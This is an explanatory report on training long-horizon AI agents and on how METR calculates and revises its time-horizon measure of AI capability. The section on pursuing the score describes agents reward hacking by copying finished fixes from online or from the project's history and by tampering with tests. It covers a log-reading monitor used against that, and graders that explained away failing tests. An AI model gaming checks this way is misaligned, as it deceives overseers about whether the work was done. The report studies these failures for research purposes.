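Most of this evidence comes from short runs with small models. The WebShop and ALFWorld experiments used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, researchers have evaluated current methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns. KLong's runs averaged 733 turns after the imitation stage. According to the survey, assigning credit to each turn will probably not be enough at such lengths, because estimating hundreds of contributions takes a lot of compute and is statistically unreliable.

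Restarting from the middle of a run also helps training credit the right steps. If 64 runs of a 500-step task begin from a correct state at step 450, about 39 of them succeed at a 1% error rate per step. Any difference in their outcomes must come from the last 50 steps, so the score is assigned only to those steps. Training can then move the starting point earlier. *VICT* describes several methods that branch new attempts from a shared beginning or from points where the model was unsure what to do.

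This works only if the developer can restore the environment exactly. The restart point also matters. Wang and colleagues found that decisive errors tend to come early in a run, so an agent that practises only the last part from a good state never encounters them.

### Training past the context window

A run longer than the context window is hard to train on because it doesn't fit in a single prompt. Liu and colleagues cut KLong's long runs into overlapping pieces that each fit in the window. Each piece began with the task and the part of the run in which the agent read the paper, followed by a section of later work. In reinforcement learning, each piece received the score of the whole run.

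After training to imitate the long runs in this form, the agent took an average of 733 turns per task, up from 115, and worked for 8.9 hours instead of 1.5. The 17-point gain on PaperBench came from this stage. It can't all be due to the cutting, because the earlier version of the model had not been trained on these runs in any form.

Giving every piece of a run the same score doesn't make credit assignment easier, because a piece that contains a brilliant diagnosis counts as much as one that contains six hours of waiting for an experiment. *Self-Credit* (2026) instead uses the summaries that the model writes at each compaction. The model has to cite the turns it rates as critical, and training gives those turns more weight. Because the model could cite the wrong turns, the method compares the cited actions in successful and failed runs of the same task and adjusts the weights accordingly.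 It beat the strongest earlier training methods on difficult search questions and on research tasks that required long searches.

### Where thousands of checkable tasks come from

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state and a verifier. Public code repositories provide all three. When a programmer fixes a reported bug, the repository keeps the report, the code before the fix, and often a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 such environments this way, from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Models did much of the work of installing each project and finding the right tests.

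For command-line work, the developers had models invent tasks from real examples, write verifiers for them, and then revise both. Their search questions came from a map of facts extracted from more than two million web pages. They threw out any question that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight attempts, since answering it didn't require searching.

Generated verifiers are often wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes instructions that relied on private chat discussions and tests that required reproducing a typo from the original code. An agent can complete such tasks only by luck. Alibaba's Qwen Team built an agent to weed out bad tasks and checked its judgments against human ones. Its best F1 score (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses) was about 95% for judging whether an instruction was clear and 81% for judging whether the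 tests matched the instruction. Models trained on the filtered tasks improved on two of three software benchmarks and did about as well on the third.

Filtering also showed that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it solved often. A training schedule that sorts tasks by difficulty and moves on to the harder ones could therefore be giving the model broken tasks.

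When an agent writes a whole program from a description, there is no existing repository to supply tests, so the Qwen Team had another agent inspect the result, run it and grade it. They tested this evaluator on 104 projects that did have hidden tests, with up to four attempts at each. An early version picked the attempt that scored highest on the hidden tests in 58% of cases. Better instructions raised this to 67%, but adding still more rules lowered it to 60%. The evaluators' mistakes included reading code without running it, fixing bugs themselves before grading, and explaining away failing tests.

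A grader that picks the wrong winner one time in three can still be useful for selecting training data. The Qwen Team reports that models trained on runs the grader had selected consistently did better than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data.

### When to check, when to retry, when to stop

Training a model on a score for the final result reinforces anything that makes success more likely, including habits nobody specified, such as checking its work. If runs in which the agent reruns the tests pass more often, training makes the agent more likely to rerun them.

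*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a game in which the agent chose items over seven periods with one shared budget. Before training, the model inspected all eight items, then picked the best combination for each period separately, spent most of the money early, and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods before buying anything and scored 1. In a second game, the untrained model bought before it had finished looking, whereas the trained model looked first. These cases were picked for illustration, but they show the kind of change one would hope for, since Zhao and colleagues often traced failures to a premise the agent never checked.

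Persistence is harder to get right. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained on progressively longer runs, labelled 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The 4K agent gave up too easily and the 12K agent persisted productively. The 16K agent was the best at recovering on tasks where problems kept arising, but it also kept working on tasks it had already solved. It would write a working script, notice a small formatting flaw, and either correct it repeatedly or break the script while trying. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts with 13 steps per run, against three of eight with 23 steps for the 16K agent. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but across all tasks, 89% of the 8K agent's successful runs finished within 20 steps, compared with 81% for the 16K agent.

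Demonstrations can teach a model to correct mistakes without teaching it to make them. GLM-5's developers left errors in the recorded runs they used for training but excluded those passages from the text the model learned to produce, so the model saw the errors only as context for learning the corrections.

A pass-or-fail score works worst for teaching a model when to stop. A run that ends with "I couldn't fix this" scores 0, and so does a run that ends with a false claim of success. One more attempt, however unlikely to succeed, has some chance of scoring 1 and carries no penalty unless the developer penalizes extra steps. Training on this score alone therefore encourages an agent to keep trying and gives it no incentive to admit failure.

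The Qwen Team collected more than 125,000 sessions in which senior engineers at the company had worked with a coding assistant, and used a model to label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Twenty percent were rejections and only 3.5% were approvals, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request. Training then raised the probability of work that preceded approval and lowered the probability of work that preceded rejection.

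The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for a model that had only imitated the same sessions. The bigger change was on the tasks it failed, where a model grading its conduct scored it 34.5% higher on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication. It made fewer pointless retries and explained more clearly what had gone wrong. Scores from a model grader are weak evidence, but the improvement is plausible because engineers complain when they have to wait through useless retries.

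### How far the habits carry over

Training on short tasks might be enough if the habits a model learns carry over to longer ones. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with fewer effective steps often handled longer versions of the task without further training.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found the opposite with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model trained by imitation. After training on four-step tasks, it completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Compounding errors alone can't explain this, because a model that makes no errors on short tasks should have none to compound. When given a correct history in the eight-step tasks, the model got 68.8% of the steps after the fourth right. Four steps in a row at that accuracy would succeed 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. So the model became less accurate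 at single steps beyond its training length, and the errors then compounded. The two studies differ in training method, tasks and probably model size, and nobody has shown which of these matters.

Transfer to other kinds of work is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared KLong before and after its reinforcement learning on benchmarks it had not trained for:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
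| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench Hard) | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Security flaws (SEC-bench) | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |
| Machine-learning competitions, above the median entrant | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

Scores improve in every row, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. All four rows cover programming work that is scored automatically, so even a large gain would be weak evidence of improvement on tasks that require judgment.

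For tasks without a verifier, developers mostly build a substitute. The Qwen Team had models grade web pages against checklists averaging 26 items. Averaged over many pages, the grades produced a ranking of eight models similar to the one people gave, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. When two individual pages were compared, the grades matched people's judgments only 34% to 41% of the time, perhaps partly because of ties. The lower figure is what matters for training, which uses individual grades. A later judge that operated each page in a browser did better, and training on pages it had selected raised a model's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84.

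It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls credit assignment largely unsolved when the final score is uncertain or subjective, and adds that in some settings the score may never arrive.

### Learning to pursue the score

Any verifier measures something slightly different from what the developer wants, and training pushes the model towards whatever is measured. The web-page judges are a mild example. A judge that only read the code and looked at screenshots gave better grades to longer code, and models trained on its grades wrote longer and longer code. This did not happen with models trained on the judge that clicked through the page.

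Software tasks offer more tempting shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online, digging it out of the project's history, or editing the tests. The Qwen Team reviewed one model's training runs after blocking the obvious shortcuts and found that most of the remaining ones didn't help runs pass. Runs that tampered with the test machinery, for instance, passed less often than average. But the 4.3% of runs that retrieved a finished solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall, and reinforcement learning amplifies that sort of difference.

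They then trained another version of the model twice, once on test results alone and once with a monitor that read each run's full log and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched recent runs for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed on three versions of SWE-bench and splits the passes by whether the run triggered the monitor.

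| Benchmark | Training | Clean passes | Passes with a shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Tests alone | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| Verified | With monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| Multilingual | Tests alone | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| Multilingual | With monitor | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| Pro | Tests alone | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Pro | With monitor | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

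The model trained on tests alone had the higher pass rate on every benchmark, but more than half of its passes on the Verified set involved a shortcut. The monitored model solved far more tasks without shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts had been replacing ordinary debugging during training.

The 0.7% figure could miss some shortcuts because it comes from the same monitor used to train the model, and that monitor would count any shortcut not on its list as a clean pass. Chen and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry in their survey. As tasks get longer and a single final score becomes less informative, developers rely more on step-by-step signals of progress, both to train agents and to evaluate them. If the training and evaluation signals are based on the same mistaken definition of progress, the evaluation will score the resulting errors as successes.

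## How the time horizon is calculated

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this scale because new benchmarks quickly become too easy to separate the leading models, and because scores on different benchmarks have no common unit. Using human time, the paper could plot GPT-2, from 2019, on the same chart as models from 2025.

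### The tasks and the people

METR chooses tasks that a newcomer can start from the instructions alone and that a program can score. Its first suite, in March 2025, had 170 of them from three collections:

- 66 single actions that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours
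- the seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each

METR needed the very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. A nine-minute task from the middle of the range is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script to convert between them. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

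METR then pays software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. Suppose four people try a task, three succeed in one, two and four hours, and the fourth fails. METR drops the failure, multiplies the three times and takes the cube root, which gives two hours. If the slowest of the three had needed 16 hours, the geometric mean would rise only to 3.2 hours, while the ordinary average would rise from 2.3 hours to 6.3. The geometric mean also suits the later calculation, which uses the logarithm of task length.

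People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the first suite. On the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR discarded the rest. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates instead.

Some tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, which METR turns into a pass or a fail. To pass an HCAST task, the agent has to reach the target score that people attempting the task were aiming for. To pass a RE-Bench task, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

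### The agent's runs

METR first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks, separate from the test tasks used to calculate its score. It uses the development set to choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe or Claude Code, and to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. If METR made these adjustments on the test tasks, it could end up with a scaffold that happened to suit those tasks, and the score would be too high.

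METR then runs the agent six times on each task in the test set, about 1,000 runs in all. (For the first suite, it did eight runs per task.) Each run starts afresh and continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. In theory the runs take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs repair. For open models, METR also has to find a company that will run the model reliably without keeping any data, because many of the tasks are private.

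After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has, for each task, a human time and a set of passes and fails. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length:

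P = 1 / (1 + exp(b(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so P is one half. Fitting the formula means finding the values of h and b that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Kwa and colleagues write the same formula in a slightly different form.

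Two success rates are enough to work out h and b by hand. Suppose an agent succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the formula implies that their natural logarithm falls by b every time the task length doubles. The log-odds are about 1.2 at 77% and about −0.6 at 35%. They fall by 1.8 over the three doublings from half an hour to four hours, so b is 0.6. At that rate, the log-odds reach zero, a 50% chance of success, two doublings after half an hour, so h is 120 minutes.

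The resulting curve gives these chances of success:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so exp(b(log₂ t − log₂ h)) is 0.25 and b(log₂ t − log₂ h) is ln 0.25, or −1.386. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives −2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon of 120 minutes. Since 2^2.31 is 4.96, the 80% horizon is 120/4.96, or about 24 minutes.

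GPT-5 came close to this example, as the two horizons tdo recorded for it imply a b of 0.56. Those of Claude Opus 4.5 from December 2025 imply only about 0.41. A lower b makes the curve flatter, so a small change in the data shifts the 50% crossing point a lot.

HCAST contains families of similar tasks, and a large family could dominate the fit if every task counted equally. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. Each task in a family of nine gets a weight of one third, so the family counts three times as much as a lone task instead of nine.

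The logistic curve fitted the first suite fairly well, apart from a jump in success rates between tasks that take under a minute and those that take longer, which come from different collections.

### Why a two-hour task isn't a coin flip

The curve uses length as the only measure of a task's difficulty. When success is averaged over all the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, length accounts for about 80% of the variation. It is a much weaker predictor of whether one model will complete one task. On GPT-5's fitted curve, the chance of success falls from 58% on a 90-minute task to 44% on a three-hour task, so GPT-5 should succeed about half the time in that range. It did, but it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third.

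So the 50% is the chance of success on a task drawn at random from those of that length. Retrying the same task helps far less than it would if each attempt were a fair coin toss. Six tosses produce at least one head 98% of the time, but six GPT-5 runs would succeed at least once on at most about two-thirds of these tasks.

"Every time" here means in all of METR's runs, which doesn't imply a 100% success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in six runs out of six. Some of the tasks in the third where the agent always succeeds probably have a success rate of 80% or 90%, and the agent would probably succeed at some of the tasks in the third where it always fails if it had a seventh or a tenth attempt.

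A two-hour time horizon could mean that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance of succeeding at each one. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between".

### The interval

METR estimates the uncertainty in the time horizon by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on random resamples of its own data. It draws task families from the suite at random until it has as many as it began with, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks in each family and the runs of each task in the same way, fits the curve again and records the horizon. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

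Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, so it mainly shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. An interval that covered only the variation from rerunning the same tasks would be much narrower. METR came close to testing this when it moved to new evaluation software and repeated the original tasks with five models, as described in the January 2026 release notes for its second suite. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270 and o3 from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. All five new results were well inside the old intervals.

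The intervals also extend further above the estimate than below it. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, the estimate was about 2.6 times the lower bound, and the upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate. A strong model fails only a few of the longest tasks, and only those failures lower the fitted success rate at long task lengths. When a resample leaves most of them out, the fitted horizon rises sharply.

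The trend is less uncertain than the wide intervals for individual models suggest, because the models share some of the error. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI relative to the time they take people, the horizon comes out too long for every model. Doubling every horizon would move the line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the rate of growth more than the horizon of any one model.

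### The March 2025 suite and its trend

Kwa and colleagues estimated how fast the horizon grew by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against each leading model's release date. The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

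OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, was above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues took this as a possible sign that growth had sped up in 2024, but they had few models from that period and few tasks long enough to measure those models. METR kept adding models to the chart through 2025 using the same task suite, ending with Claude Opus 4.5 in December.

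### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR released a second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition, the human time or both. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, were easy to reward-hack or had faulty scoring.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated time horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

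METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models. These seven show how the estimates moved, with the 95% interval in brackets:

| Model | March 2025 suite, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
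| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell outside its old interval, and only slightly. But the horizons of older models mostly went down and those of newer models went up. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 54 to 91 times that of the first GPT-4, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the changes to the new mix of tasks and to noise between runs. The switch to new software mattered less, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system.

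METR has published horizons of 110, 94 and 121 minutes for o3, all obtained by essentially the same method, so anyone quoting a horizon needs to say which version it comes from.

### Past the end of the suite

The leading models soon outgrew the new suite as well. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 with a horizon of 14 and a half hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularization, the part of the fit that keeps the curve's parameters from becoming extreme when there is little data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein stressed on Twitter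 that the measurement is extremely noisy.

The longest task in the first suite took 30 hours. With a b of 0.6, the formula gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 31% chance of completing a task of that length, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon a 56% chance. The second agent would usually complete even the longest tasks, so METR could still fit a curve, but it would cross 50% at a task length beyond any in the data.

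On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The same day, METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Extending the suite was slow because people had to be timed on the new tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. To add 50 tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human times per task, METR would need 300 attempts and 12,000 hours of skilled work if half of all attempts failed, as roughly half did in the first suite. That is nearly five times the hours it used for the whole first suite.

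### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published the next version of its task suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also added a few open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and people had to score these. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week comes from this suite, in which the human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal reports.

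The fit uses METR's figure for each task's length, so if the estimates for the long tasks are all twice the true time, the horizon of a model in that range comes out about twice as long as it should. Timing people on even a few of the long tasks would give a rough check on the estimates.

### The record and the pace

The table lists the highest 50% horizon METR had published at each date. The 2025 figures are the ones METR listed in January 2026, which differ by a few minutes from those it first announced.

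| Published | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 h 49 min | 48 min to 3 h 55 min |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
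| January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 h | — |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h (corrected) | 5 h to 66 h |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | — |
| November 2026 (new suite) | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 h | — |

The intervals of neighbouring rows overlap heavily, so the order of any two neighbours could be wrong, but the rise over the whole table is far too large to be noise. The 80% horizon has also risen, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

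A doubling time of d days means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. Small differences in the doubling time therefore become large differences in yearly growth:

| Models in the trend | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 207 days, about 7 months (166–240 days) | 3.4 times (2.9–4.6) |
| 2023 to 2025 | March 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times (3.3–7.1) |
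| 2023 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times (4.8–10.6) |
| 2024 to 2025 | March 2025 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent leading models | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

(METR usually rounds the long-run figure to seven months, which gives 3.3 times a year.)

The starting date affects the estimated doubling time at least as much as the suite does. On the same tasks, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 89, because time horizons grew faster among later models. The 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November does not necessarily mean that growth slowed, because it comes from a different suite and a different set of models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, also put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about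 threefold before 2024.

Press accounts of the November update give the original chart's doubling time as four months, close to the 131 days of Time Horizon 1.1. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes to about seven hours by November 2026. The reported figure is about 40 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

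Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, which they expected a model to reach between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings, and at 3.6 months each, a model would get there around July 2027.

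## How far time-horizon estimates can be trusted

That projection starts from a single estimate of about 40 hours, and METR's longest estimates are its least certain. Errors come from the choice of tasks, the fitted curve, the human completion times and cheating by the agents. Some make the estimates too high and others make them too low.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. In Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the 228 tasks had an estimated length of 16 hours or more.

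Running each of those five tasks several times adds little evidence, because a model's runs on the same task usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 26 models and found that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Repeated runs of five long tasks therefore give only a little more information than one run of each. An agent that can do half of all 16-hour tasks would pass at least four of the five about 19% of the time, just because of which tasks are in the suite, and its fitted horizon would then be much too long.

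This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little with which to set an upper limit. The lower limit is better supported because most of the suite's tasks are shorter than five hours. METR had added long tasks in January 2026, but within weeks they were not enough to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite could establish only that the model's horizon was many hours long.

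A task suite that is too easy can badly distort a time-horizon estimate. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, adding hypothetical long tasks cut the model's single-pass estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

The suite of November 2026 should fix this for current models, because it contains tasks well beyond the old limit of 30 hours, including some longer than 40 hours. But METR mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long the new tasks take people. It has checked the accuracy of such estimates only on tasks that people also completed, and few of those took longer than a working day, so nobody knows whether estimates for tasks of several weeks are equally good. The new open-ended tasks also need human graders, who can disagree.

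### What the curve does with a careless mistake

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in several other ways, each of them defensible.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 h |
| Weibull curve instead of the logistic one | about 11 h |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
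| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Every alternative is shorter than 12 hours, and every one lies inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The standard fit gives long time horizons partly because of how it treats careless mistakes. It chooses the curve that makes the observed results most likely, so it heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance on a five-minute task and the agent fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, ten times the 0.69 drop for a failure on a task at the agent's 50% horizon.

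The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the curve. A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, which shortens the 80% horizon. It also predicts more successes on long tasks, which lengthens the 50% horizon when the suite has few long tasks to constrain the fit. The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also flattened the curves. It tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made growth look a little faster than it was.

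A shared slope avoids much of this, because one model's odd failures can no longer determine the slope of its own curve. METR compared the alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. This is a fairly strong reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 to the estimate of 12 hours, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

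### Reliability above 50%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written just after METR published its estimate for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the headline figure allows too much failure. He calls a 50% success rate "a low bar" and points out that the old suite still had plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95%.

He is right about the 80% horizon, because Mythos Preview's, at about four hours, was well inside the suite's range. But the 80% figure comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure. The agent in the earlier example succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, which gives it a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If its successor still succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks but now succeeds on 55% of four-hour ones, the curve gives it a 50% horizon of six hours and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes.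 The 80% horizon has fallen even though the successor does at least as well at both lengths.

METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in a January note on the measure's limitations. METR would prefer a flexible curve whose only constraint is that the probability of success never rises as tasks get longer. It had not adopted one, partly because the 80% horizon began as a robustness check and partly because it wanted the method to be easy to understand.

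METR says that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a single broken task could change the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, since those two trends are alike. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't show how long a task a user can delegate when failure would be serious.

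*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, makes the more drastic claim that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss argues that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower an agent's success more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own checks make an error that large hard to believe. One alternative it tried was a rolling average, which takes the agent's success rate on tasks of similar length. Across all the methods METR considered reasonable, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied about twofold, and the alternatives mostly raised it. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and for the strongest models their curves nearly matched the plain logistic curve.

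*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's fixed success-rate thresholds make models look worse than they are, because people also fail many of the long tasks. It instead defines the horizon as the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post forecasts that agents will match people at all task lengths around 2026 or 2027.

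Comparing agents with people is fair in principle, but the task length at which their success rates cross is hard to measure reliably. Human success falls slowly with task length, so when an agent's curve is close to the human one, a slight change in either moves the crossing a long way. If the agent is ahead at every length, the curves don't cross. METR collected the human attempts in order to time the tasks. Some of the people who failed may have given up because the work was no longer worth their time, which would make human reliability look lower than it is.

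### Whether each doubling adds the same difficulty

METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by giving every task a difficulty of its own, θ, and every model an ability, α. The chance p that a model succeeds on a task follows from the two:

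ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where β is the same for all models. This is item-response theory, which testing organizations use to place students and exam questions on one scale. A task that most models fail gets a high θ however long it takes a person. The statisticians then modelled θ as

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

where t is the human time. The function f can bend but can't decrease, and the two effects allow a task, or a whole family of tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests. Their model also allows for the fact that repeated runs tend to end the same way, so a task that METR ran many times doesn't count as many independent pieces of evidence. METR's formula is close to the special case in which f is a straight line.

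The fitted f, which relates human completion time to difficulty for a model, is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

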